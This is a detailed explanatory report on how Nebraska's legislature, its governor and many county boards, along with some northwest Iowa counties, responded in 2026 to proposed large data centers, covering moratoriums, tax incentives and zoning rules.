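The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1010* (2026) applies these provisions to data centers with a peak demand of 10 MW or more. By September 30 each year, the owner or operator must report to the Department of Water, Energy, and Environment and to the Legislature's Natural Resources Committee. The report has to give:

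- the center's name, developers, owners, address and floor area;
- its annual electricity demand and water use;
- the sales tax exemptions it uses or expects to use, and any payments under the state's two main incentive programs;
- its measures to save energy or manage its load, its commitments to renewable energy, and its service life.

Flatwater Free Press noted in the spring that Nebraska had no central record of where its data centers were, who owned them or how much water they used. The reports should fill that gap, but they will not give a county everything it needs. They go to state bodies rather than county boards, and the section does not require the state to publish them or set a penalty for failing to file. They also describe existing centers, whereas Conrad had wanted companies to disclose their plans when they asked for a connection.

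LB1010 also requires owners and operators to pay the full cost of decommissioning a data center and to sign a "community benefit agreement" with the communities it affects. The bill does not define an affected community or set a minimum benefit, so a county has a lot of room to negotiate but no guaranteed result.

A separate part of the bill covers any customer that wants a new or expanded connection for more than 20 MW at one site. Before a utility studies the request, the customer must pay $50,000 or $1,000 per megawatt, whichever is greater, so a 300 MW campus would pay $300,000. The customer must also show that it controls the site and disclose any similar request elsewhere that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. These requirements should help utilities tell serious projects from speculative ones, but utilities must keep the information confidential, so a county board may not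 see it.

A utility has up to a year to finish its study, but a county may have to decide on the permit in about six months. The county board could therefore have to vote before anyone knows which new power lines the project would need.

### Which tax incentives remain

Accounts of Nebraska's tax incentives seem to conflict. Conrad spoke in July of "preferential tax treatment, a bunch of it", but the National Conference of State Legislatures left Nebraska off its list of states with data center incentives. The history of two programs, which Jacobson described in a column that month, explains the difference.

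The older program, the Nebraska Advantage Act, had a tier of benefits for data centers, and some of the five centers operating in Sarpy County received them. The state stopped taking applications in 2021, though some businesses still benefit from the program. Its replacement, the ImagiNE Nebraska Act, is the general business program that the national list leaves out. A company that invested more than $50 million could recover all the sales tax it paid and the personal property tax on its equipment without having to create any jobs. Local governments kept the taxes on land and buildings.

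Under Pillen's July 20 order, new data centers cannot get approval for ImagiNE benefits. The governor's announcement does not mention canceling existing agreements, so older centers may still be receiving refunds. Bamer (2026) reported in *Pillen rescinds ImagiNE Act tax incentives for new Nebraska data centers* that Pillen did not know how much data centers had received under ImagiNE but called it "too much". The annual reports under LB1010 should eventually provide figures.

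### The executive order of July 20

Executive Order 26-17 has three main provisions, according to the Nebraska Governor's Office's *Gov. Pillen Signs Executive Order on Data Centers*.

The first bars the state from approving data center applications under the ImagiNE Act. Pillen initially said this applied to large-scale centers, then clarified that it covered all new ones. Jacobson's column still described a hold on "large data center applications".

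Under the second provision, the departments of Economic Development, Revenue, and Water, Energy and Environment must jointly review proposed projects and determine whether each is in the state's best interest. The announcement does not say what happens to a project that fails this review, or give the departments any power to overrule a county that has approved one.

The third requires the Department of Water, Energy and Environment to set up a data center task force to protect the state's natural resources. The department's director, Jesse Bradley, said the task force would work with Nebraska's natural resources districts, which manage groundwater locally, and look at whether county officials had the tools they needed for zoning.

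"This is not a moratorium on data centers," Pillen said at the signing. He added that any center a local government chose to pursue would have to follow the order's guidelines. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, criticized the order. Its *Nebraska Executive Order Against Data Centers Makes State Tax Policy Worse* quotes the group's president, Pete Sepp, calling the order "an effective moratorium" because data center builders would lose benefits that other businesses could still claim. Pillen was right in law, because the order does not stop a developer from applying for a county permit or building without refunds, or suspend the deadlines in LB663. Its practical effect depends on how much the refunds matter to companies choosing a site. Pillen and Jacobson both argued that such wealthy companies did not need the refunds.

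However, Pillen has not been entirely consistent. In his August column, he wrote that the order "formalizes the pause" he had put on data center development when he took office, then added that it was not a complete ban.

The order also revived the argument over LB1261. Lynne Walz, the Democrat running against Pillen for governor, accused him of having lobbied senators for "these same incentives" less than four months earlier. LB1261 contains no tax incentives, but its supporters had voted down AM2123, an amendment that would have withheld them from the power plants. Bamer found that of the four senators who stood with Pillen at the signing, Jacobson and Tony Sorrentino had voted against the amendment, Eliot Bostar had voted for it, and Rob Clements had not voted. Jacobson later explained that the amendment had never had a committee hearing and might have affected data centers with existing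 incentives. Those are reasonable objections to the drafting, but nobody offered a narrower version before the session ended. Jacobson conceded to Bamer that "the heat has turned up" on the subject since then.

### The task force and the 2027 session

In August, Pillen appointed 17 people to the task force. *Gov. Pillen Announces Appointments to the Newly Created Data Center Task Force*, from the Nebraska Governor's Office, lists members drawn heavily from organizations that would power, build or supply data centers. They include the heads of the Omaha, Lincoln and statewide public power utilities, the chief executives of Tenaska and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, and executives from the construction company Kiewit and the engineering firm HDR. Two managers of natural resources districts and an executive of Omaha's water utility bring water expertise. Micaela Wuehler of Lincoln County and Angi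 Burmeister of Sarpy County represent counties. Nobody on the list represents an environmental organization or a residents' group.

Pillen asked the members to assess the effects of data centers on water, power grids and local infrastructure, and to make sure that county officials had zoning guidelines and other tools to manage growth. The second task overlaps with the county association's toolkit and matters most to counties that adopted moratoriums to give themselves time to write rules.

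The task force held its last meeting on Thursday, November 19, and adopted a resolution with its findings and recommendations for the Legislature (Kleiber, 2026, *Nebraska's data center task force sends recommendations to Legislature*). The governor's announcement did not describe the four recommendations, which are for the 2027 session (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nebraska Data Center Task Force Adopts Resolution With Four Policy Recommendations*).

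Jacobson plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would write the ban on incentives into law. A governor can rescind an executive order, but a statute would also bind later governors. He wants large data centers to pay sales and personal property taxes without refunds, and cities and counties to keep deciding whether to allow them. Pillen wants to go further and, "at the very least", impose additional taxes on data centers.

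The Legislature is due to convene on January 6, 2027, according to Stateside's *2026 Nebraska Legislative Session Wrap Up* (2026). Counties whose moratoriums run into the summer may know the session's outcome before they finish their own rules, but Cherry County's moratorium is due to expire eight days after the session opens.

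## The Tenaska and Google plans in southeast Nebraska

Much of the argument over LB1261 was about a project that no company had announced. Flatwater Free Press, a nonprofit newsroom, made it public in March 2026 in *Google proposes Nebraska data center requiring more power than all of Lincoln*. After agreeing not to identify its source, the newsroom had obtained documents from a private meeting that a Nebraska public power district held in January. Google was proposing a very large data center with its own gas-fired power plant, and the Omaha energy company Tenaska would be responsible for the plant.

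The documents gave no location, but Tenaska had been signing land options in Gage, Lancaster, Cass and Otoe counties since December. By mid-September, Otoe, Cass and Gage had adopted moratoriums, and Lancaster had chosen a task force.

### The proposal in the January documents

The data center could need between 1,000 and 3,000 MW. Customers of Lincoln Electric System, the city's utility, together need about 800 MW on the hottest summer days. The project would have to draw more than 2,400 MW to fit the usual description of it as needing more than three times Lincoln's peak. At exactly 1,000 MW, it would need a quarter more than the city and would narrowly miss the protection that LB1261 gives private power plants.

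Grist, an environmental news organization that reported the story with Flatwater, said the plant would be combined-cycle. Such plants burn gas in one turbine and use the waste heat to drive another. At full size, the proposed plant could produce more than twice as much power as Gerald Gentleman Station, the largest plant in Nebraska at 1,365 MW. The companies would also capture its carbon dioxide. Kenneth Gillingham, an energy economist at Yale, told Flatwater that no gas or coal plant of that size in the United States does this. Google announced its first carbon capture project only in October 2025, for a 400 MW gas plant in Illinois.

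The center could open as soon as 2029. Tenaska's chief executive, Chris Leitner, told legislators in February that the company had reserved more than $2 billion of generating equipment, which could be available in late 2028. That timing would fit a 2029 opening, but Leitner did not say the equipment was for a Nebraska project.

Google and Tenaska did not answer Flatwater's questions. The pipeline company Tallgrass Energy, which the documents list as a possible gas supplier and carrier of the captured carbon dioxide, denied having any partnership for a new data center or a Tenaska gas plant in the state. Kenny Zoeller, the governor's director of policy research, came closest to confirming the project when he acknowledged that the companies tied to it had taken part in the discussions that led to LB1261, but he said no investment had ever depended on the bill. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural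 Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* lists the project as "Unconfirmed by Google". There is good evidence that the companies were discussing a project in January, but very little about how far they have taken it.

### Tenaska's land options

Landowners and officials heard different descriptions of what Tenaska wanted to build. Rick Wheatley, who owns about 80 acres in Otoe County, told Flatwater that a Tenaska representative called him in the fall of 2025 about plans for a 2,000-acre site by a gas pipeline. The representative said a power plant there might supply an AI center, but then "backpedaled" and called the project a business park, according to Wheatley, who turned the offer down. Early in 2026, another representative told three members of the Gage County board about a gas plant in the northeast of the county that would serve an industrial park with manufacturing, a data center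 or both. Emily Haxby, one of the three, understood that the company might want 1,000 to 3,000 acres.

Tenaska signed the options through two limited liability companies. Flatwater Free Press added them up from county deed records and updated the count in May.

| County | Acres under option, March 11 | Acres under option, May |
|---|---|---|
| Gage | At least 1,000 | At least 1,509 |
| Otoe | Nearly 300 | At least 1,454 |
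| Cass | At least 860 | At least 1,123 |
| Lancaster | At least 450 | Nearly 680 |
| Total | More than 2,600 | About 4,770 |

The total nearly doubled in about two months, with most of the growth in Otoe County. Later figures exist only for Cass County. *Cass County Commissioners Adopt 12 Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026), by the residents' group Cass County Data Center Watch, put Tenaska's options there at 1,664 acres as of July 18. Weissert and Bryan's late August Associated Press story, *Polarized America united around one issue* (2026), put them at more than 1,300 acres and said Tenaska might still sign them, but deed records show it had already signed many by May.

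These options cover far more land than the 2,000 acres Wheatley heard about. The Cass County land, along Highway 75 south of Murray and Beaver Lake, is too far from northeast Gage County for both to belong to one campus. Tenaska was probably keeping at least two possible sites open, so a moratorium in one county could push the project toward another without ending it.

One of the landowners was State Senator Myron Dorn, whose district includes Gage County. Dorn had given Tenaska an option on about 80 acres there and had not disclosed it as a possible conflict of interest when Flatwater Free Press called him, according to its article *Nebraska lawmaker among those who optioned land for potential data center project*. Dorn said he had not read LB1261 or realized it was about to come up. He filed a disclosure the next day, as the Legislature began debating the bill, but chose not to abstain.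 The filing did not require him to, and he argued that the bill would benefit any landowner who might deal with a private company. But Tenaska needed the bill if it wanted to connect a gas plant to the grid, so the bill's passage made a sale of Dorn's land more likely.

### A separate project from Google's center in north Lincoln

Hayworth reported for Siouxland Public Media in July that Tenaska was helping to build Google's data center in north Lincoln. This almost certainly confuses two projects. Google confirmed in August 2023 that it was behind the north Lincoln center, then a $600 million plan for about 580 acres near Interstate 80 and North 56th Street (Gonzalez, 2023, *Google confirms Lincoln's $600M data center*). The center is already running and buys its electricity from Lincoln Electric System. It accounts for 11 percent of the utility's retail revenue, according to the Lexington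 Clipper-Herald.

Flatwater listed Google's three existing Nebraska locations as north Lincoln, Papillion and Omaha, and treated the Tenaska proposal as a new location. Construction continues at north Lincoln, which may have contributed to the confusion, but none of these accounts connects Tenaska to that work.

Tenaska has spoken only in general terms. In June, a representative told Cass County's planning commission that the company wanted to build a gas plant "paired with a large industrial user" and was very early in the process. In August, spokesperson Leighton Elise Eusebio told the Associated Press that Tenaska was exploring whether it could feasibly generate power for large loads, "whether that is a data center or other form of economic development." Neither Tenaska nor Google appears to have confirmed the January proposal since then, chosen a site or applied for a county permit.

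### The meeting in Adams and the Otoe County vote

Residents learned of the plans from Flatwater's reporting and from neighbors Tenaska had approached. Jon Cannon of the county officials' association advised developers to talk to rural residents early. When people hear about a big project from a neighbor's land deal, he said, "they get very excited, and not in a good way."

Within weeks of the March story, on April 1, the Gage County board held off on a moratorium and asked its planning and zoning commission to review the matter, as Kennedy (2026) reported in *Gage County sends data center review to planning and zoning commission*.

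On a Sunday late that month, nearly 70 people came to the community center in Adams, a Gage County village of about 500, where organizers told them what they had heard about the gas plant and the data center. Anna Wolken, who helped organize the meeting, said the main worry was water, since both facilities would use it. Attendees could only speculate about the effect on local supplies because no company had published a plan. They also discussed how to voice their concerns and whether to seek a countywide moratorium.

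Otoe County acted first. In May, its board suspended for up to a year the permits that a new data center would need, according to Commissioner Chuck Cole. Wynee Benedict of Nebraska City had cited the Google proposal to the commissioners and asked whether the county had enough water and who would pay for the power. Another resident, Jim Nemec, accepted that the county needed time to study the issue but worried about its habit of refusing things and suggested that it might need to "say 'yes' to a few things."

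Benedict and her neighbors planned to research the effects of data centers before a county committee presented draft rules. Otoe County does not appear to have published a draft yet, and its pause ends no later than May 2027.

### Gage County's two moratoriums

The Gage County planning commission held a hearing on a proposed moratorium on June 16. People lined the walls of the district courtroom in Beatrice and filled the one next door. When Janice Jacobsen of Adams asked who favored a moratorium, almost everyone raised a hand, Nebraska Public Media reported. The only speaker against it was Eli Waring, an associate developer at Tenaska, who warned that even a short pause could discourage businesses. After four hours, the commission unanimously recommended an 18-month moratorium.

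The Board of Supervisors then took seven weeks to act. In July, residents urged the board to schedule its own hearing. "I think it's important that the community members get a say in this," Ryan Dorn of Cortland told the supervisors, as Schlotterbeck (2026) reported in *Gage County supervisors urged to schedule data center hearing*.

On August 5, after 11 people spoke about data centers during public comments, the board adopted an eight-month moratorium that it could extend. The vote was 5–2, according to the Gage County Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting* (2026). Haxby and Rick Clabaugh voted against it, though they probably didn't oppose a pause. Haxby had also voted against cutting off the discussion, and immediately after the moratorium vote she moved to hold a public hearing on the 18-month moratorium the commission had recommended. Clabaugh seconded the motion, which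 passed 7–0.

Residents therefore got a shorter pause first and their hearing later. LB663's permit deadlines had taken effect on July 18, and without the early pause a developer could have filed an application while the county was still arranging a date and venue for the hearing.

The hearing took place on September 2 in the Hevelone Center at Beatrice High School. Residents again asked for the full 18 months (Kennedy, 2026, *Residents urge Gage County to adopt 18 month data center moratorium*). The agenda allowed for a vote that afternoon (Gage County Board of Supervisors, 2026), but the supervisors did not decide until September 16, when they approved a 12-month moratorium (Sears, 2026, *Gage County approves 12-month data center moratorium*).

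The eight-month pause would have ended in early April 2027. If the new term runs from the September vote, the pause will last until September 16, 2027, a little over five months longer. The county needs the time to write rules specifically for data centers, and no draft seems to be public yet. The board's September 2 agenda also included a hearing on another zoning matter, new livestock regulations.

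### Cass County's draft rules

Before Cass County adopted a moratorium, Zoning Administrator Jim Chappell drafted a new section of the county's zoning regulations, 8.25, at the suggestion of some county commissioners. The planning commission held a hearing on the draft on May 11. It heard concerns about water and electricity, listened to a representative of the Omaha Public Power District explain LB1261, and voted 7–0 to postpone its decision, according to the Cass County Planning Commission's *Planning Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026).

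At the June 8 meeting, commissioners disagreed about how much say developers should have in the rules. Commissioner George Tesar Jr. thought the draft might be restrictive enough to keep companies away. He suggested an overlay district, a set of extra rules that can apply across several zoning districts, instead of requiring data centers to go only on industrial land. Tenaska's representative asked to give the company's views. The Cass County Planning Commission recorded a 4–1 vote to wait another month while Chappell met with Tenaska and looked into overlays. Chairman Alan Mueller also wanted to hear from other developers. Chappell objected that it was not appropriate for developers to contribute to regulations at all.

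The industrial requirement was still in the draft that the commission approved 8–0 on July 13. The main provisions were:

- A data center would need industrial zoning and a conditional use permit.
- Its cooling system would have to recirculate water "where feasible".
- The developer of a hyperscale center would have to file a plan showing how many megawatts it would add over time.
- The county could approve only projects that would have no significant environmental harm, or whose harm the developer could avoid by the county's standards.

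Cass County has very little industrial land, so the industrial requirement is strict if the commissioners refuse to rezone other land. But a developer could ask them to rezone a farm, a possibility that worried Tesar in July. The phrase "where feasible" is also weak, since a developer could argue that recirculating the water would cost too much. These details matter more under LB663, which requires a county to base its permit decisions solely on its zoning regulations.

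Because of such doubts, the commission asked for an outside review of the draft and, at the same meeting, recommended a moratorium. Chappell told the members that the county could have both. According to the Cass County Planning Commission, Commissioner Felthousen had argued for quickly adding some protection to the regulations but also voted for the moratorium. Tesar, who cast the only vote against it, told Nebraska Public Media afterward that the rules would work and it was time to decide. He also knew of at least three developers considering the county. One of them may be CyrusOne, a data center operator that controls nearly 400 acres outside Plattsmouth but has announced no project there.

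By then, Jayden Speed, whose family owns a farm in the county, was leading a residents' group called Cass County Data Center Watch, KMTV reported. The group said hundreds of people had attended the July meeting. On August 11, residents were lining up outside the courthouse by 7 a.m., an hour before the county board met.

Fourteen people spoke for the moratorium that morning, one spoke against it and three were neutral. On the draft rules, one speaker was in favor, two were against and five were neutral. The Cass County Board of Commissioners (2026) voted 5–0 both to adopt the 12-month moratorium and to postpone the rules until September 22. The commissioners do not appear to have adopted the rules since. The moratorium runs until August 2027.

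Data Center Watch called the vote "a step in the right direction" and asked Tenaska to hold town hall meetings. Its press release also overstated the certainty of the Google project, saying Flatwater had reported that Tenaska and Google "were partnering to build" a 2,000-acre power plant and data center. Flatwater had reported a proposal that might not go ahead, and the 2,000-acre figure came from Wheatley's conversation with Tenaska's representative, not from the documents.

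### Lancaster County's task force

Lancaster County, which surrounds Lincoln, had the smallest share of Tenaska's options but more interest from other developers. Landowners had signed purchase agreements covering more than 1,400 acres near Hallam, in the south of the county, for a possible hyperscale data center connected to Stark Power. A company linked to Arevia Power of Nevada held a four-year option on more than 560 acres northwest of Lincoln. *Developer Eyes More Than 560 Acres Northwest of Lincoln* (Vail, 2026) reports that Arevia's chief development officer, Ricardo Graf, called that project preliminary.

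Commissioner Matt Schulte proposed a 12-month moratorium in August after hearing from constituents around Hallam and in the far southeast of the county. It would have stopped building permits, conditional use permits and the start of construction on land under county jurisdiction. Two commissioners and three county or planning department employees would have studied the issue during that time. The board revised the resolution on August 27 and planned to take it up again two weeks later, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Lancaster County Considers Data Center Moratorium*.

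By September 15, Schulte had dropped the moratorium in favor of a task force. The county's zoning does not provide for data centers, so a developer first has to persuade the county to amend it. Someone had already proposed such an amendment, and Schulte told Adcox that the county would not consider it until the task force finished. LB663 sets no deadline for changing zoning regulations, so the county could still make the developer wait without a moratorium.

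This arrangement gives residents less certainty than a moratorium would. Schulte's statement has no fixed end date, and the board could take up the amendment at any time. A developer might also apply for a permit anyway, which would start the LB663 clock.

The task force is to recommend where data centers should go, how large they should be and what procedures developers should follow. It will also look at water supplies, wastewater and the effect on electricity rates. Schulte wanted strong representation from rural residents, who live under the county's zoning rules. The county planned about six meetings between October and the end of December, a timetable Schulte called "very aggressive". The recommendations could therefore arrive months before the moratoriums in Otoe, Cass and Gage counties expire.

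## How the other Nebraska counties responded

In Gage, Cass and Otoe counties, residents and officials were reacting to Tenaska's land options. Most of the other Nebraska counties with well-documented moratoriums had no known data center project when they voted. Some counties chose a permit requirement instead of a moratorium, and a few said they would refuse any application. Lincoln County voted down a moratorium twice but had data center rules by the end of August.

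### The survey of all 93 counties

Nebraska Public Media asked every county about its current and future rules. Of those that answered, 27 had recently revised their comprehensive plans and zoning, were revising them or were about to start. The broadcaster did not publish how many counties answered, so the 27, or 29 percent of the state's counties, are a minimum, and the true share could be much higher.

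Some of the 27 did not cite data centers as their reason for the revision but were taking them into account. Keith County zoning administrator Cody Fenwick said leaving data centers out of the county's new plan would be irresponsible. "You cannot stop a legal activity, but you can regulate it," he said.

A moratorium is useful to a county partway through such a revision, because a project approved under the old code could undercut the new one. On July 2, Nebraska Public Media listed eleven counties with moratoriums: Box Butte, Butler, Custer, Dundy, Furnas, Harlan, Hayes, Johnson, Kearney, Otoe and Seward. It did not give the moratoriums' dates or lengths, or name any projects involved. County records and other news reports supply those details for three of the eleven and for six counties not on the list.

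| County | Vote | Length | Project in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Willow | September 22, 2025 | 12 months | None identified |
| Butler | March 16, 2026 | Apparently about nine months | A solar farm; talk of a data center at Brainard |
| Otoe | May 2026 | Up to 12 months | Tenaska's land options |
| Seward | June 30, 2026 | 12 months or until new rules take effect | None named |
| Loup | July 2026 | 12 months or until new rules take effect | None named |
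| Cherry | July 14, 2026 | 6 months | None named |
| Logan | July 15, 2026 | 12 months | None named |
| Gage | August 5, 2026 | 8 months, then 12 months by a vote of September 16 | Tenaska's land options |
| Cass | August 11, 2026 | 12 months | Tenaska's land options |

### Butler County's dispute over a solar farm

Butler County's moratorium covers data centers, but the debate was mostly about solar panels and chicken barns. The county had no zoning and was preparing a comprehensive plan. Its planning commission proposed a pause on wind, solar, data centers, battery storage and landfills, and 15 people spoke at a hearing on March 16, according to the minutes of the Butler County Board of Supervisors (2026).

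Brian Boerner of Sandhills Energy told the supervisors that his company had worked on its solar project for seven years. He said it had invested $15 million, placed $100 million in irrevocable equipment orders and started construction in February. He asked the board to exempt the project by name. The planning commission's text would have exempted projects already under construction, but the county's planning consultant, Tim Keelan, advised removing that clause because it is hard to determine when construction has begun. The board removed it and adopted the moratorium 4–1, with two of the seven supervisors absent.

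Tony Krafka cast the dissenting vote. He had told Sandhills Energy in 2019 that the county had no zoning and required no permits, and he thought it unfair to blame the company for relying on that. He also doubted that any new project would start in the next nine months, which suggests that the pause was to last nine months.

Data centers came up only briefly. Supervisor Brad Vandenberg mentioned talk of one in Brainard. Its developer had not yet approached the county or the township. Keelan said 90 percent of about 800 responses to a county survey favored a moratorium, so the board had public support for the wider pause.

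The moratorium is less secure legally. Under the Nebraska Supreme Court's decision in the Perkins County hog case, a county's land use regulation is invalid if the county had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the regulation. Keelan expected to finish Butler's plan in June, three months after the vote, and the zoning regulations by September 1. Sandhills Energy could use that ruling against the moratorium unless the county had an older plan in force.

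### Moratoriums with no project in sight

Seward County's commissioners passed a resolution on June 30 that named no company or site, although the county borders Lancaster County, where Tenaska held some of its options. The vote was 3–0 with two members absent, according to the minutes, which were published with those of the Seward County Board of Equalization (2026). Chairperson Misty Ahmic read the resolution aloud and invited comments, but nobody spoke for or against it.

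Ahmic said residents had called her about water before the meeting and that she had spent time researching data centers. She planned to meet a geologist and local natural resources district officials about a possible groundwater study.

The Seward resolution uses almost the same income-based definition of a data center that Lancaster County considered in August, with the same possible loophole. It also bars the start of construction, and it ends automatically when new data center rules take effect.

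Logan County's commissioners were rewriting their comprehensive plan and zoning regulations, neither of which addressed data centers. Commissioner Jon Hill told Nebraska Public Media that several residents welcomed the business a center might bring, while others worried about water and electric rates. He had read about campuses of 3,000 to 5,000 acres and wondered why they needed so much land. Hill disagreed with Tenaska's warning that a moratorium makes a county look closed to business, because the board had made clear that the pause would last only until the new rules were ready.

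In Loup County, an attendee named Kyle Shepard came to a July meeting to discuss a moratorium, and the commissioners adopted one the same day, according to the minutes of Loup County (2026). The county attorney spoke of writing specific regulations "once more information is received", but the resolution published by Loup County describes hearings on permanent rules as already underway. This mismatch is another sign that someone adapted the text from elsewhere. It could weaken the county's case if a developer asked a court whether the county was using the pause to plan.

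Hitchcock County, in the southwest, adopted a moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining two weeks after denying a request for a data mining operation on January 21, 2025, according to *Nebraska Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory that runs to April. The county held a hearing on new zoning rules that March and then allowed both uses by conditional permit in two types of district. In October it approved a data center for MB Club LLC. Hitchcock is the clearest Nebraska example of a moratorium that led to rules and then to an approved project, although the inventory does not give the data center's size.

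### Why the totals differ

On July 15, Logan County became "the 12th county in the state" with a moratorium, by Nebraska Public Media's count. That count leaves out Cherry County, which had voted for a pause the day before, possibly because its pause covers conditional use permits in general and doesn't mention data centers.

Other July totals covered different stages of the process. On July 16, a Public News Service story carried by KXCV (2026) reported that "more than a dozen" counties had "approved or advanced" moratoriums. Four days later, *Pillen ends data center tax breaks but urges Nebraskans not to 'overreact'* (Reyes, 2026) reported that about a dozen had enacted one. Both totals can be right. Thirteen counties had adopted moratoriums (the twelve on the broadcaster's list plus Cherry), and planning commissions in Cass, Gage and Garfield had recommended three more, for a total of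 16 adopted or pending. Nebraska Public Media reported on July 14 that Saline County was still deciding whether to have a moratorium.

Even the count of 16 was too low, because it omitted Loup County and Red Willow County. Red Willow's moratorium dated from the previous September. *Nebraska Moratoria* lists Red Willow but omits Butler County, which had adopted its moratorium about six weeks before the inventory's cutoff. Many of these votes appear only in the minutes of small county boards, so any list compiled from news reports or questionnaire replies will probably miss a few.

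The July survey lists Johnson County both among the eleven counties with moratoriums and among those that would allow a data center with a special use permit. Both could be true if the permit rule is permanent and the moratorium has temporarily suspended it. The county may also have given an unclear answer, or the broadcaster may have made an error. Without Johnson, the July 2 total would be ten.

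Cass and Gage counties adopted moratoriums in August. That brought the known total to 17, counting Johnson County and assuming none of the earlier moratoriums had ended early. Nobody appears to have repeated the statewide survey since July. Red Willow County's 12-month moratorium ran until September 22, so the total drops to 16 unless the county extended it. The total would rise by one if Garfield County's board followed its planning commission's advice to adopt a moratorium, but there seems to be no later report of a vote.

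### Permits, refusals and an open door

In May 2026, Madison County set requirements for data centers to obtain a special permit rather than adopting a moratorium. Flatwater Free Press noted that the permit process allows more oversight and public input. The requirement does not expire as a moratorium does, but developers can apply at any time, which starts the time limit under LB663.

Marv Fritz, the planning and zoning administrator of Holt County, in the northeast, told Nebraska Public Media he was open to anything that would help develop the county. Holt had no data center regulations, and a developer would need only a special use permit. Getting one may be complicated, since the county would first have to find a use in its regulations that fits a data center.

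Clay and Cuming counties said they would deny any application, but they would still have to issue each denial in writing and on time. A moratorium on accepting applications avoids most of that work. Clay County's supervisors were discussing one by July 21, according to the county's minutes (Clay County, 2026).

Lancaster County gave the question to a task force of 13 members, according to Breen (2026), in *Lancaster County creates data center task force*.

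The ten counties with neither a zoning department nor a planning commission have the fewest options, because a data center campus is likely to need farmland where city and village rules don't apply. These counties would also find it hard to adopt a valid moratorium if they have no comprehensive plan. More than ten counties may have no zoning. Butler County would not have been among the ten because it had a planning commission, but a developer there had needed no county permit.

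### Lincoln County's two refusals

Lincoln County's seat is North Platte, more than 200 miles west of the city of Lincoln, which is in Lancaster County. Lincoln County's planning director, Judy Clark, had been studying data centers for about two years. The county had recently completed a new comprehensive plan, and had used a moratorium to hold off wind and solar projects while it finished that plan.

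Lincoln County's five commissioners first discussed a data center moratorium on June 1. The minutes show that they had just spent more than an hour in closed session on "emerging economic development opportunities", though nothing in the minutes connects that session to data centers. Commissioner Joe Hewgley disliked the word "moratorium" and wanted a specific time frame. A 90-day hold failed in what Von Kampen (2026) called a test vote (*Hold on Lincoln County data centers fails test vote, still in play*). The commissioners then postponed the matter until after a training session run by the county officials' association. They also unanimously told the planning commission to review all zoning rules on data centers, according to the North Platte Post (2026).

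The board still disagreed after the training. When it met again on June 8, Kent Weems and Micaela Wuehler both said the training had left them with more questions than answers. Weems was troubled that the regulations did not distinguish small data centers from very large ones. Wuehler, whom Governor Pillen later appointed to the state task force, wanted the county to take the same care it had taken with wind and solar, and said LB663's deadlines would create pressure.

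Jerry Woodruff replied that the county already had the tools to attach conditions to a project. Chris Bruns argued that the county had waited so long on wind and solar because it was finishing its comprehensive plan, which was now done. He asked Clark whether the county could already regulate water use, noise and setbacks for a data center of any size. "We can do that today," she answered, according to *Lincoln County Commissioners Reject Data Center Moratorium, Regulatory Review to Continue* (Peck, 2026). Clark disliked the state's permit deadlines and agreed that the county needed better rules, but she thought it could control a project under the existing ones. She had no applications and expected new rules in August. Bruns, Hewgley and Woodruff voted the moratorium down, 3–2.

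Clark's assurance was not true of the county's I-1 industrial district, where data centers were a permitted use and a developer would not have needed a conditional use permit or a board vote. The commissioners did not close that gap until July 20, six weeks later.

Lincoln County residents made a second attempt to get a moratorium on July 13. The county's minutes list 37 people who commented on data centers. Clark told the board that the largest cooling system she had considered would take 1.5 million gallons to fill and would need topping off after five or six years. Judy Pederson, a planning commission member, asked whether another six months mattered for a project that would last 30 or 40 years, and noted that the board could lift a moratorium whenever it was ready. Wuehler thought a pause would show that the county was serious and would calm the debate. Opponents of the moratorium again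 argued that the county was equipped to review projects individually, according to KLKN-TV's *Lincoln county commissioners reject data center moratorium again*. The board rejected the six-month moratorium by the same 3–2 vote as before.

Within three days, county election officials had confirmed a recall drive against three of the five commissioners, Nebraska Public Media reported. The outlet did not name the three, but three commissioners had voted no. The outcome of the drive does not appear to be public, but all five commissioners were still in office on August 31.

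The Lincoln County board voted 4–0 on July 20, with Wuehler absent, to make data centers a conditional use in the industrial district, according to the county's minutes. Von Kampen reported in *County Board shuts down risk of data centers evading permits* that the board ratified the change a week later, so nobody could build a data center in the county's rural areas without public input and the board's approval.

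The Lincoln County board considered full rules on August 31, at a hearing of almost an hour and a half. Residents criticized the draft section by section, speaking about noise, backup power and what happens when a center closes. Elizabeth Tegtmeier asked the board to change "may" to "shall" in places. Clark warned that stricter regulations would leave the county less able to make choices. Weems, who had twice voted for a moratorium, now favored adopting stronger rules at once and improving them later. The board then adopted the rules 5–0 and sent the new section back to the planning commission for refinement, according to the county's minutes. In a separate vote, it made "ancillary" data centers, presumably those that support another business, a permitted use in six kinds of district.

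Lincoln County had data center rules 12 weeks after it first rejected a moratorium, while Cass County, which adopted one, postponed its draft. The comparison does not show that moratoriums slow the work, because Lincoln County started with a finished comprehensive plan and a planner who knew the subject, advantages that Logan County, for example, could not match. Lincoln County was also under little time pressure, since no developer had applied by mid-July. The planning commission does not appear to have sent back a revised version of the rules. North Platte's mayor, Brandon Kelliher, told the commissioners on August 31, at a separate hearing on permit procedures, that the city would soon consider rules too.

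## The Salix site and the moratoriums in northwest Iowa

Woodbury County's moratorium does not apply to the project that prompted it, because the town of Salix annexed the site in April 2026, two months before the county supervisors voted. The annexation moved about 900 acres of farmland from county zoning to the town's. An affiliate of the utility MidAmerican Energy acquired options on the land, intending to pass them to a company that would build there. In August, the county asked a court to decide whether Salix had followed Iowa's annexation law. If the county wins, its moratorium could apply to the site.

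### The annexation and MidAmerican's options

Salix is south of Sioux City and has 295 residents, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Potential data center sparks moratorium push in northwest Iowa*. The annexation was voluntary, meaning landowners asked for it. Most accounts put the annexed area at about 900 acres, though Hayworth (2026) put it at 950 in *More NW Iowa counties joining Woodbury in placing moratoriums on data centers*. County Supervisor Matthew Ung said he did not want another community to "increase the size of our town eightfold overnight" without telling residents. If his figure is right, Salix covered about 130 acres before the annexation.

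The site is bounded by Old Highway 75, 260th Street and Charles Avenue, according to a letter MidAmerican sent the city council on June 8, reported in *900-Acre Data Center Proposed for Salix, Iowa* (Oladimeji, 2026). The company explained that its affiliate, Midwest Capital Group, had acquired the options to transfer the property to a future customer. Unlike Tenaska in southeast Nebraska, MidAmerican was preparing a site for a customer that would buy its electricity.

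A MidAmerican representative confirmed the company's involvement at a council meeting on June 10. MidAmerican would not name the companies it was talking to, so residents debating the location had no developer to question.

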